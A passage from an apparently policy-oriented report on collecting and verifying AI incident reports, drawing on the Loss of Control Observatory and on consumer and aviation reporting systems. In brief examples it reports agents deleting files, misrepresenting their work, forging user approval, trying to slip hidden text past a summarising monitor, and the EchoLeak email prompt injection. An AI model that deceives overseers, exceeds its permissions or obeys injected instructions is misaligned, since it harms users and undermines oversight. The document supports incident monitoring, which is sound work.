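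The number of incidents that people posted fell between March and June before rising again. Agent use probably did not halve over that period, and the agents had not become less capable. People may instead post about incidents in waves, when a new product appears or a story spreads. The agent that deleted a user's emails attracted wide attention in February. In July, GPT-5.6 came out and Matt Shumer's post about his lost files spread widely. Deduplication can merge repeated accounts of Shumer's case, but it should not remove a different user's story that his post prompted. A wave can therefore reflect both new failures and a greater willingness to talk about them.

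The observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by August 9. Sina's article describes this as a running total in its text, but its headline and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) attribute the incidents to 2026 alone. CLTR said that most had caused no major harm. Tommy Shaffer Shane, the paper's first author, argued that AI companies should stop assuming such behaviour happens only in tests.

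Some coverage made the incidents sound worse than most of them were. The News International listed cases from users' posts alongside cases that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed, including harmful actions by models during security testing. The OECD monitor then picked up the story. Its entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), justifies the label "incident" partly by citing cyberattacks on real people. Those attacks apparently came from the disclosed tests, not the posts on X. A reader of the entry could easily conclude that hundreds of users had reported something similar.

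### What news-based databases mostly miss

The OECD monitor classifies news stories, so it filed the July figures as one entry, although they represented more than 300 incidents. Journalists are also unlikely to write about an incident that affects one developer, such as an agent falsely saying it had saved a file.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents, though they give no figure. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident IDs in the database from May to July 2026, covering AI failures of every kind. The observatory covers a much narrower field but recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone.

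Part of this gap comes from different definitions. The database requires harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and many of the observatory's cases would not qualify because the user noticed in time or had a backup. The database contains some of the larger losses of this kind, such as the loss of Shumer's files. The observatory mainly adds smaller failures, including some of the near misses that no widely adopted system collects.

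The observatory could also avoid the long delays of news-based databases, because software can find a post within minutes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could use the method to detect emergencies. So far, however, the published results have been retrospective. CLTR released the July figures on August 28, when users had been discussing the GPT-5.6 deletions for about seven weeks. To show that the method can provide early warning, the observatory would have to identify a new problem before it became widely known.

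### What posts on X leave out

The researchers searched only X, where software professionals and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented. They expect to find many more cases on Reddit and on the programming platform GitHub. For example, the developer who lost about 48,000 files to Claude Code reported the loss on Reddit. The observatory would find such a case only if someone also posted about it on X with an image or a chat link. The observatory probably also misses most posts in other languages, because the listed search words are English.

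Many people who use agents at work cannot post publicly about incidents. A screenshot of a bank's failed database migration might contain customer data or reveal a weakness in the bank's systems, and the employee who posted it could lose their job. Missing these incidents may be especially serious because companies give agents access to more valuable systems than most private users do.

Other users never realise that anything went wrong. A user who believes an agent's invented test result, for example, has no reason to report it. The observatory depends on covert behaviour that somebody has uncovered, so it will tend to miss successful deception. If its count falls, models may have become more honest or better at hiding what they do.

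It also cannot detect what happens inside AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the companies' models. These episodes and the observatory's incidents may differ in kind and severity, so the totals are not directly comparable. But the totals suggest that the posts on X cover a small part of what the companies could report.

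Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend checking their method against companies' internal monitoring, experiments and reports to regulators, and do not present it as a replacement for that information. The observatory has also called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

### Testimony from people harmed by chatbots

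Some of the most serious reported harms from chatbots develop over weeks or months of conversation. A user may become convinced that a chatbot is conscious, or that the two of them have made a world-changing discovery, and the chatbot may keep agreeing. The observatory is poorly suited to finding such cases because its scoring model is instructed not to treat a post as credible evidence of scheming if the user seems paranoid or conspiratorial, or is engaged in long role-play about an AI's consciousness.

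That rule makes sense for a project about scheming, since such a conversation is little evidence of whether a model is secretly pursuing a goal. But it excludes many of the people who may be suffering most. The dataset includes a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot reinforced a user's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide, but the evidence of harm came from a court filing and the press, not from the user's own post.

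The Human Line Project asks people for their stories instead of searching their posts. Etienne Brisson started it in Canada in 2025, after a family member was hospitalized after intense conversations with a chatbot. The group has gathered hundreds of accounts from users and their relatives, describing delusions, stays in psychiatric hospitals, broken marriages, lost savings and suicides. It also offers support, which gives people a reason to get in touch that a reporting form doesn't.

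Accepting accounts from relatives overcomes one of the observatory's main limitations. A person in the middle of a delusion may regard the chatbot as a trusted friend and see nothing to report, while a spouse or parent notices that they have stopped sleeping or quit their job. Relatives can also report on behalf of someone who has died. They can describe what the person was like before, which screenshots don't show and which matters for judging whether the chatbot made a difference.

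A volunteer who receives such an account can ask how long the conversations were, whether the person had been ill before, and whether the chatbot ever suggested seeking help. Some users can provide months of chat history, which a researcher could use to see how the chatbot's answers changed as the user's beliefs became more extreme. The observatory usually has one post with a few images, and it removes the user's name before analysis, so its researchers would have to trace the original post to ask the user anything.

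Testimony has its own biases. People who contact a support group for victims of chatbots already believe that a chatbot was to blame, and grieving relatives may not know what else was happening in the person's life. People whose conversations with a chatbot helped them through a crisis have no reason to contact the group. The group also campaigns for safer products, so a company could question how it selects the cases it publicises. Each account may take hours to process, so a small organisation cannot handle 183,420 of them.

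The two methods therefore find largely different incidents. A developer whose agent wiped a folder is likely to post the evidence on X within the hour and has little need for a support group. A mother whose son has been in hospital for a month may have no screenshot and may not want to discuss his illness publicly, but she may be willing to tell someone who has been through the same thing.

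## Checking whether a report is true

A screenshot on X and a mother's account of her son's illness both need checking before anyone acts on them. Whether such a report is true depends on four separate questions:

- Did the exchange happen as the reporter describes it?
- Did the user provoke it, for example with role-play, a jailbreak or an instruction saved earlier?
- Did the AI system cause the harm?
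- Does the fault lie in the model or in the product around it, such as its hidden instructions, filters, tools and permissions?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the invented case of the pharmacy customer, the daughter's screenshot is fair evidence that the chatbot recommended three tablets, and her mother's plain question suggests that nobody provoked the answer. The screenshot cannot show that the tablets made her mother faint, though a doctor might be able to judge that. Neither the daughter nor the doctor could tell whether the mistake came from the model itself or from the pharmacy's hidden instructions.

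Who has to fix a problem depends on whether the model or the product is at fault. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that xAI traced the behaviour to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. Users could easily have blamed the model's training instead.

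Users can blame the wrong model. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent running on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so, then passed off its own work as Opus's for seven hours. If the user had complained to Anthropic during that time, they would have reported a model that was not involved.

### Five kinds of evidence

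People outside the company can offer five main kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bare account | The loss, the date and the circumstances | The reporter may misremember, exaggerate or mistake an ordinary error for something worse |
| Screenshot | The wording of the exchange | Anyone can edit it, and it leaves out what came before |
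| Shared conversation link | A copy of the exchange on the company's own website | Instructions from outside the conversation may not appear |
| Full log | The order of prompts, commands and results, with times | The reporter can alter a file on their own machine, and the log may not make clear who wrote what |
| Reproduction by a second person | Evidence that does not depend on the reporter's honesty | A real failure may not recur, and a successful repeat does not prove the original event |

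Faking a screenshot takes little skill, because web browsers let users edit a page's text before capturing it. One image in the observatory's collection appears to show Claude trying to get hidden text past a second model, which summarises Claude's reasoning for users. If the image is real, it is evidence that a model can try to deceive another model that summarises its reasoning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify the image. Their scoring model gives lower scores to posts that look like jokes or advertising, but a careful forger would avoid making a post that looks like either.

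They consider shared links impossible to fake, which makes a link much better evidence that an exchange took place, though it is weaker evidence of why the chatbot answered as it did. Suppose a user saves an instruction in a chatbot's settings to play a machine that hates people, then opens a new conversation, asks an innocent question and shares the link. Readers would see a real answer, possibly without the instruction that produced it. Information the chatbot remembered from earlier conversations could have the same effect. Links are also little help with coding agents, which mostly work outside chat windows.

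A full log can be misleading even if nobody has tampered with it. In another of the observatory's cases, Claude generated a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed the message had come from the user. Someone reading only the text might conclude that the user had given permission. To check, an investigator would need the record of which program produced each message.

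Reproducing the failure avoids most of these problems, but AI models can give different answers to the same prompt. If a failure appears with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A failure that occurs 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 attempts, and a tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the dangerous tablet answer, which the imagined researcher got six times out of 50, the tester would need about 24. The company may also have changed the model or its filters since the original event, and then more attempts won't help.

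Reproducing a failure shows that it can happen, but the reporter may still have invented their own case after reading about someone else's. The best report therefore combines a record of the original event with a reproduction by someone who has no stake in it.

### What only the company can supply

The table below lists the information that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have and who usually holds each item. "Company" means the developer or the deployer.

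| Information | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | |
| The user's prompts and the visible answers | User and company |
| The system prompt | Company only |
| Web pages, emails and other material the agent read | Company, and the user in part |
| The model's full written reasoning | Company only, though users may see a summary |
| Records from filters and other software around the model | Company only |
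| **System documentation and access** | |
| The exact model version and its settings | Company, though users can sometimes see the version |
| Training records and logs of recent changes | Company only |
| The same version of the model, to rerun the case | Company only, unless the weights are public |
| **Tools** | |
| Their names, versions and permissions | User, toolmaker and company |
| Their state and errors during the session | Company and whoever operates the tool |

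The most serious limit on public reporting is that companies control much of the evidence. To explain a failure, an investigator has to rule out other explanations, and several of the most likely ones leave traces only in company records. A changed system prompt, a broken filter and a flaw in training could all produce the same bad answer. Outsiders can therefore often show that a system fails and how to reproduce the failure, but they cannot show why it fails unless the company helps or is forced to.

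In several cases, outsiders have made progress on their own. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private data. They proved this without Microsoft's logs, and Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after they reported it. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. Outsiders also lacked the documentation to judge whether the fix was adequate.

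Hugging Face could likewise reconstruct the break-in from its own records, but it learned whose agent was responsible only when OpenAI came forward.

The argument is weaker when the user is also the deployer. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, and it then made changes that left that computer unusable. He was running Claude inside his own software, so he controlled the instructions and could record every command. The owner of the agent that publicly attacked a volunteer programmer could also publish its system prompt without asking an AI company. That disclosure made deliberate provocation a less likely explanation, but it depended on the owner's willingness to share.

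The limit applies most strongly to chatbots and agents that run on a company's servers. A user who runs an agent on their own machine may have everything except the training records and the model's full reasoning. If the model's weights are public, other people can also rerun the case on the same version.

Companies do not always have the answer either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with full access to its own records, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes to training, each apparently beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. The records may also no longer exist. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. If a relative reports a user's breakdown two months later, the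 user's own copy of the conversation may be the only one left.

### Asking the company to respond

Consumer agencies have long received complaints that they cannot verify. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sends most complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies to the company involved. The company checks whether the person is a customer and answers within 15 days, or within 60 if it gives an interim explanation first. The CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Database* lists a complaint once the company confirms that the person is a customer, or after 15 days if the company has not responded.

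This process can handle millions of complaints a year. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the agency received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent about 6 million of them to companies, which answered 99.6% on time. Companies closed 53% with only an explanation, 37% with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a credit record, and fewer than 1% with a payment. These outcomes don't establish whether a complaint was true, because a company may correct a record to avoid an argument or reject a valid complaint.

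An AI company could do something similar by confirming that a session took place, without admitting fault. This would catch most fake screenshots but would not answer the other three questions. The company would need a user account or session number, and a log it had not yet deleted.

The CFPB's figures also illustrate the risk of letting the accused company check the complaint. In 2025 companies sent back about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud by the consumer, and the public database omits such complaints. One credit-reporting company accounted for more than 90% of them. The totals don't show whether it attracted far more abuse than its competitors or was quicker to suspect fraud. An independent body could check a random sample of rejected complaints, and an AI reporting system would need a similar safeguard if companies could declare that a session never happened.

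On August 14, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stopped publishing consumers' descriptions of what had happened to them (Orrick, *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations*, 2026). It argued that these accounts were one-sided and unverified, that it could not in practice verify them, and that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. It still collects complaints and sends them to companies. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) objected that companies fix problems because complaints are public. A fall in the share of complaints that end in relief would support that objection, although other changes the agency made to the process that year could also explain such a fall.

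### Publishing both sides

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) takes a different approach on its website SaferProducts.gov, where it publishes reports of injuries and dangers without first asking the manufacturer to confirm them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. The reporter describes the product, its maker, the harm or risk of harm, and the approximate date. They also give their name and postal address, consent to publication, and affirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge.
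2. The CPSC sends the report to the manufacturer, within five business days where practicable. It withholds the reporter's name and contact details unless the reporter agrees to share them.
3. The manufacturer can submit a comment for publication. It can also argue that the report is "materially inaccurate", meaning false or misleading in a way that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. Whoever makes that claim has to prove it.
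4. The CPSC publishes the report no later than the tenth business day after sending it to the manufacturer, even if it has not yet decided on a claim of inaccuracy. If it later finds an error, it has seven business days to correct or remove the information, and it prefers correction.

The CPSC warns readers in a prominent notice that it does not guarantee the accuracy of the reports. This arrangement is sensible for AI incidents too, because a company that wants to dispute a report has to produce evidence, most of which only the company has. A developer could answer a claim about its chatbot by publishing the relevant part of the log, with the user's consent.

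The CPSC's rules would exclude some AI reports. The agency does not publish a report if it cannot identify the manufacturer, so if a user knew only a chatbot's nickname, their complaint might go into an internal file. An agency running an AI version of the system could accept a report that names only the deployer, such as a pharmacy chain, and identify the developer later.

### The Company Doe case

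The first lawsuit over SaferProducts.gov concerned a single report. In 2011 a local government agency in Maryland told the CPSC that a seven-week-old boy had died in a baby carrier. An investigation found that he had choked on something, according to the Associated Press' *Ergobaby is 'Company Doe' in product safety case*.

The manufacturer called the report materially inaccurate. The CPSC removed some of the disputed information and proposed several versions, but the company rejected them all. That autumn, the company sued to stop publication and asked to appear only as "Company Doe". The trial court kept the entire case secret until after it had ruled.

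In July 2012 Judge Alexander Williams Jr. ruled for the company and permanently barred the CPSC from publishing the report. He found that it described "no sensible relation to the child's use of the carrier". The law requires the harm to relate to the use of the product, so it was not enough that the baby had been in the carrier when he died. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Holds that CPSC's Decision to Publish Report of Harm* (2012) quotes the judge as putting the odds behind the agency's decision at "significantly lower than a coin flip".

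The CPSC appealed but withdrew in December 2012, while three consumer groups continued to challenge the secrecy. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that sealing the case had violated the public's First Amendment right of access, and that the judge should not have let the company use a false name. The opinion, attached to the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2014), left the ban on publication in place because nobody was still appealing it. The company, Ergobaby, identified itself the following month, and the trial court unsealed the full record in June, according to Public Citizen.

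The first ruling allowed a manufacturer to keep a report out of the government's database if the causal link was too weak, but the second did not let it keep the lawsuit secret. The first ruling came from a single trial court and does not bind other courts. Ergobaby also received national news coverage of the allegation, which probably drew far more attention than one database entry with the company's comment beside it would have.

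A death after months of conversation with a chatbot could lead to a similar dispute, because it may be unclear whether the chatbot contributed to the death. A government database of AI incidents would need a clear rule on how strong the evidence of causation must be before it publishes a report. Ergobaby sued under a law that governs federal agencies, which would not apply to a private database, but a company could still sue a private publisher for defamation.

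### Capturing the evidence automatically

Much of the evidence in a report depends on what the user thought to save, but software can save it for them. From 2020 to 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran RegretsReporter, a browser extension for people who regretted watching something that YouTube had recommended. When a volunteer reported a video, the extension could also send the videos and recommendations that had led to it.

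A viewer who wrote to Mozilla from memory could have named the upsetting video but probably not the five before it. The trail of earlier videos helped show whether the viewer had gone looking for such material. The equivalent question for a chatbot is whether the user provoked the answer. The trail could not show why YouTube's system had chosen the video, because that information stayed on YouTube's servers.

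A similar extension for AI chatbots could save the whole conversation, along with the time, the model name shown on the page and any visible settings. With the user's consent and a way to remove private details, it could send a copy to an independent recipient as soon as the user pressed a button. This would prevent reporters from accidentally leaving out important messages, but it would not stop a forger from altering the page before the extension read it. The recipient would still lack the system prompt and the model's full reasoning.

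Companies can connect a report to those records more easily. According to Ezell and colleagues, people who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs, but only OpenAI can look them up. A company could let outsiders check exported conversations by attaching a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone changes the text. An independent recipient could then confirm that the exchange was real without asking the company, but would still have to work out what caused it.

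### Form letters and fake reports

The CFPB's experience also shows that people can overwhelm a complaint system when filing brings a reward. An accurate record of an unpaid debt can lower someone's credit score, and some businesses offer to get such records removed by disputing them. The CFPB attributes the growth in credit complaints partly to these businesses, social media influencers who encourage people to complain, and AI tools that act on a person's behalf. Complaining often works, since credit-reporting companies gave non-monetary relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million a year earlier.

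*How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026) compared 3,837,184 published complaints from 2015 to 2026 and found that three in five of those from 2025 matched another word for word. A quarter of all the complaints came from 204 letters, each used about 4,700 times on average. An identical letter may still be true, because someone with a real mistake on their credit record may use a template they found online. But an investigator can learn almost nothing from it about what happened to that person.

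People rarely gain much by reporting an AI incident, so most public systems have probably not faced many false reports made for gain. That could change if reports helped people win compensation or hurt a competitor. A prankster can already fool a journalist with one convincing fake screenshot, and a group could file hundreds of reports to make a model look dangerous.

The CFPB's newer defences mainly make it harder to create false identities. Users who open an account must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and people who complain for someone else must say so. The agency also plans to check postal addresses. These measures would slow down one person posing as 500 victims, but they would do little to stop 500 real people who each agreed to send a false report. They could also discourage honest reporters who need anonymity.

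Security researchers suggested to FLARE-AI's designers that software could compare the meaning of reports. Such software could also catch a campaign in which a language model rewrites each letter. But it would group those fakes with genuine reports of a common failure, such as the dangerous answer about tablets. To tell the fake reports from the genuine ones, a recipient needs evidence from outside the text, such as different session numbers that the company can confirm or signed copies of the conversations.

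Rejecting every report that seems to come from an AI would be a mistake. Someone who has lost their files may ask a chatbot to help describe the loss, particularly if they are writing in a second language. McKenna used Claude Fable 5 to prepare and write up his analysis of the copied complaints. If a report describes a repeatable failure, the recipient can try the steps, whoever wrote it. In the pharmacy case, 24 attempts would probably be enough to check the report.

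## Protecting privacy and the people who report

A conversation complete enough to convince an investigator usually contains much more than the chatbot's failure. People ask chatbots about symptoms, paste in documents from work and describe quarrels with relatives, sometimes in one session. People who report an incident can consent to sharing their own private information, but not that of others they wrote about. Relatives who report on someone's behalf face a similar problem. A mother who tells the Human Line Project about her son's stay in a psychiatric hospital discloses his medical history, and he may be too ill to consent.

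### Redacting a transcript

Suppose an engineer called Ana works for a battery firm with 12 employees. She tells a chatbot that she is 31 weeks pregnant and needs to plan handing over her work. Over the next 60 messages she pastes in test results for an unreleased battery and explains that Tom, a colleague who has just finished treatment for alcoholism, shouldn't have to visit a client alone. When she then asks what she can take for back pain, the chatbot suggests ibuprofen, which doctors advise against late in pregnancy. Her pharmacist notices the mistake before she takes any, so this is a near miss, and Ana wants to report it.

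| In the transcript | Redacted version | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's name and employer | "User", "company" | Almost nothing |
| Tom's name and treatment | "A colleague" | Almost nothing |
| "31 weeks pregnant" | "[health detail]" | The reason the answer was dangerous |
| 60 messages with battery data | Deleted | Possibly the cause, if the chatbot lost track of the pregnancy in a long conversation |
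| Date and time | "Spring 2026" | The model version and system prompt in use at that moment |
| Conversation ID | Deleted | The company's quickest way to find its own log |

If Ana leaves out the pregnancy, ibuprofen is an ordinary answer to a question about back pain, and the report no longer shows a failure. She could write "late pregnancy" instead, which is less precise but still shows the problem. The battery data is harder to deal with, because a tester who tries the shortened conversation may get a correct answer and conclude that Ana was wrong. She could replace the data with invented results of similar length, but she would have to rerun the conversation to see whether it still fails.

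Removing the names won't hide Ana from people who know her. In a firm of 12, "a pregnant engineer who works on batteries" is probably enough to identify her. Colleagues who recognise her could also guess who Tom is if the report still mentions his treatment.

Redaction also makes a report harder to verify. If a company digitally signed whole conversations, the signature would no longer match once Ana redacted anything. Signing each message separately would let her withhold some messages while outsiders checked the rest. They would still have to trust her about what she withheld, since a missing message might have told the chatbot to ignore the pregnancy. Ana could instead show the whole conversation to a recipient who publishes only part of it, but she would then have to trust the recipient.

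### Three ways to handle identity

FLARE-AI, the Loss of Control Observatory and the aviation reporting system that NASA runs for the US regulator protect reporters in different ways.

| | FLARE-AI | Observatory | Aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the report | The reporter writes it | Software finds a public post | The reporter writes it |
| What the system keeps | Nothing, by default | The post, without username, display name or user ID | A record without identifying details |
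| Who can ask the reporter questions | Recipients who have the reporter's contact details | Anyone who traces the original post | NASA's analysts, for a limited time |
| Main weakness | Each recipient keeps a copy under its own rules | The wording can lead back to the author | Nobody can reopen the original report |

FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally by default, so Ana's report exists only as a file on her computer until she sends it. Longpre and colleagues point out that a central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. But if Ana sends the file to five organisations, her privacy depends on all five keeping it confidential.

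The observatory uses posts that are already public, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues reason that users shared them to raise concern about an AI system's behaviour. They remove account details and use only language models that do not retain inputs for training. This offers limited protection, because anyone can search X for a post's wording and find its author. A screenshot may also name a colleague of the user, who never agreed to the post and whose name would need to be redacted separately.

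### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, the United pilots reported the incident to their company's internal programme and United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines. Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, gives a slightly different account in *Secret is safe*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. She says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had received the information but "didn't know what to do with" it.

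The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union said the regulator could not be the recipient and suggested NASA, which took over in April 1976. Anyone can now report a danger in aviation to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process:

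1. The reporter writes an account of what happened. A separate part of the form, the identification strip, holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. These reports keep the person's name.
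3. If a hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert without identifying details to an organisation that can correct it.
4. The analysts choose some reports for closer study and may phone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it to the reporter, without keeping a copy. It removes names and removes or generalises dates and times. An airport may become "ZZZ".
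6. The edited record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The system received 106,087 reports in 2023. Both agencies say that nobody has ever breached its confidentiality. According to AOPA, the system has a staff of 28, and only about 7% of reports reach the online database.

The FAA gives reporters two kinds of protection. It will not use a report, or information derived from one, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may still learn of a violation from another source and make a formal finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

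- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof. After NASA destroys the original, the pilot holds the record linking them to the report and can choose whether to use it.

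The FAA could strip names and destroy originals itself, but pilots would have to trust the agency that can suspend their licences. Pilots are also less likely to feel threatened by a phone call from an analyst who can't punish them. But only the FAA can waive its own penalties, so the system needs both an independent recipient for reports and a cooperative regulator. The failed 1975 programme suggests that the recipient mattered a great deal, although an FAA official also pushed for stronger immunity before NASA took over, which complicates the comparison. People also report for reasons other than immunity, since about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, according to AOPA.

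The drawback of NASA's independence is that it can send alerts but cannot order anyone to act on them. The FAA also continues to protect information that companies provide. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order covering certain safety information that industry groups share.

In an AI version, the recipient of reports would above all have to be independent of AI companies. Ana has little to fear from a regulator, but the AI company could close her account and her employer could dismiss her. NASA's paper gives another reason when it discusses airlines' internal reporting schemes. Fear of liability can distort an airline's investigation, and the airline may suppress information that makes it look bad. If the airline doesn't share its reports, other airlines also learn nothing from them, as happened before the TWA crash.

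Aviation's exclusion of accidents would fit AI badly. People harmed by a chatbot are among those who most need protection when they report, and they have usually done nothing that calls for punishment. The aviation model seems better suited to near misses and to employees who fear admitting their own mistakes.

### Anonymity and follow-up

NASA's analysts can use the strip with a reporter's contact details only until they return it. The recipient of an anonymous report has no contact details to use, but a return channel can partly solve this. The reporting site gives the reporter a random code without asking for a name or email address. The investigator leaves a question under that code, and the reporter uses it to log in and reply. Contact ends if the reporter loses the code or forgets to come back. The site could make a reply more likely by telling the reporter when to check for questions.

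Wei and Heim found that fear of being identified is a major reason people do not report incidents, and that this fear persists even in anonymous systems. A lack of confidentiality can also change which kinds of incident people report. An AI incident reporting system that required names might therefore receive many reports about deleted files but few about suicidal thoughts.

A return channel cannot stop a company from using an AI transcript to identify the reporter. If Ana sends the chatbot's developer an anonymous report with an exact quotation, the developer may be able to search its logs for the same words and find her account. Paraphrasing would make that harder but would weaken the evidence. The search would fail if the company had already deleted the log, but the company could not then use the log to explain the chatbot's failure. An anonymous transcript can hide the reporter from the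 public but often not from the company, so reporters also need the company's promise not to retaliate.

### Terms of service and safe harbour

Researchers who try to get past a chatbot's safeguards are more likely to have broken rules than ordinary users who come across a dangerous answer. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, later a lead author of FLARE-AI, and his colleagues described the risks to such researchers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited this research. Companies could suspend a researcher's account, often without a formal appeal, or sue under US laws against hacking and against bypassing copyright protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, called this an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate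 safety flaws.

Longpre and his colleagues asked companies for two commitments:

- a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities;
- a technical safe harbour, under which it would not suspend or restrict researchers' accounts for such work.

Their 2025 paper *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* also called for legal safe harbours. The main practical objection is that a researcher testing a jailbreak can look exactly like a criminal using one. To help tell them apart, the 2024 proposal would have independent third parties review applications in advance or examine suspensions afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly rejects blanket immunity and would require researchers to show they had met published conditions. It adds that companies could make most of these promises by contract,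 without waiting for a law.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic's protection is narrower. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the company promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The policy covers technical weaknesses in websites and similar systems but excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address and has a public form for techniques that reliably extract information about biological threats, but its promise not to take legal action does not clearly cover the testing that led to a jailbreak report.

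Researchers cannot know how Anthropic will judge good faith, whereas pilots can check most of the FAA's conditions before they report. But AI companies could not simply copy the aviation rule, because it covers only inadvertent violations and researchers break safeguards on purpose. A useful safe harbour has to depend on how researchers test and what they do with the results.

In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne offered its customers a standard set of protections for AI researchers. Companies that adopt them promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The protections cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026). A researcher testing a pharmacy's chatbot might therefore need promises from both the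 pharmacy and the developer of the underlying model.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control over outside research. OpenAI, for example, selects members of its own testing network and commissions their work. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment. Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer said the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

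None of these promises would release Ana from her duties to her employer. If her contract forbids her to share the battery results, she could lose her job for sending the full transcript, even if the AI company welcomed the report. She would need her employer's permission, or a recipient that accepts a version without the data.

### Evidence that is illegal to keep

People who report AI incidents usually do well to save all their evidence, but Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting child sexual abuse material may be illegal, even when an AI system generated it. Image and video generators are especially prone to producing such material. A well-meaning user who takes a screenshot and sends it to an incident database could create legal trouble for themselves and the database's operators.

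Of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such reports. Google's vulnerability programme sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. FLARE-AI's opening question about such material comes before the reporter can upload any evidence. Guidance reduces the chance of an accidental offence, but it does not settle what researchers may lawfully do when testing whether a model can produce such images.

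### When to publish an unfixed flaw

A report that explains how to reproduce a failure may also show people how to exploit it. Security researchers therefore often tell the company privately and publish only after it has fixed the flaw or an agreed period has passed. Meanwhile, other users remain exposed to a danger they don't know about.

Whether early publication reduces harm depends on what users and attackers can do with the information. Suppose a flaw harms *h* people a day, a share *s* of them would protect themselves if they knew about it, and publication would lead attackers to harm an additional *a* people a day. Publishing early prevents more harm than it causes if *s* × *h* is greater than *a*. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the comparison helps distinguish some common cases where early publication reduces harm from others where it increases harm.

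| Flaw | What users can do if they know | What attackers gain | Sensible approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files by mistake | Restrict its access and make backups | Little | Publish at once |
| A jailbreak extracts dangerous biological information | Almost nothing | A working method | Withhold the method until it no longer works |
| Hidden text in an email makes an assistant reveal private data | Disconnect the assistant from email | A working method | Warn users but withhold the details |

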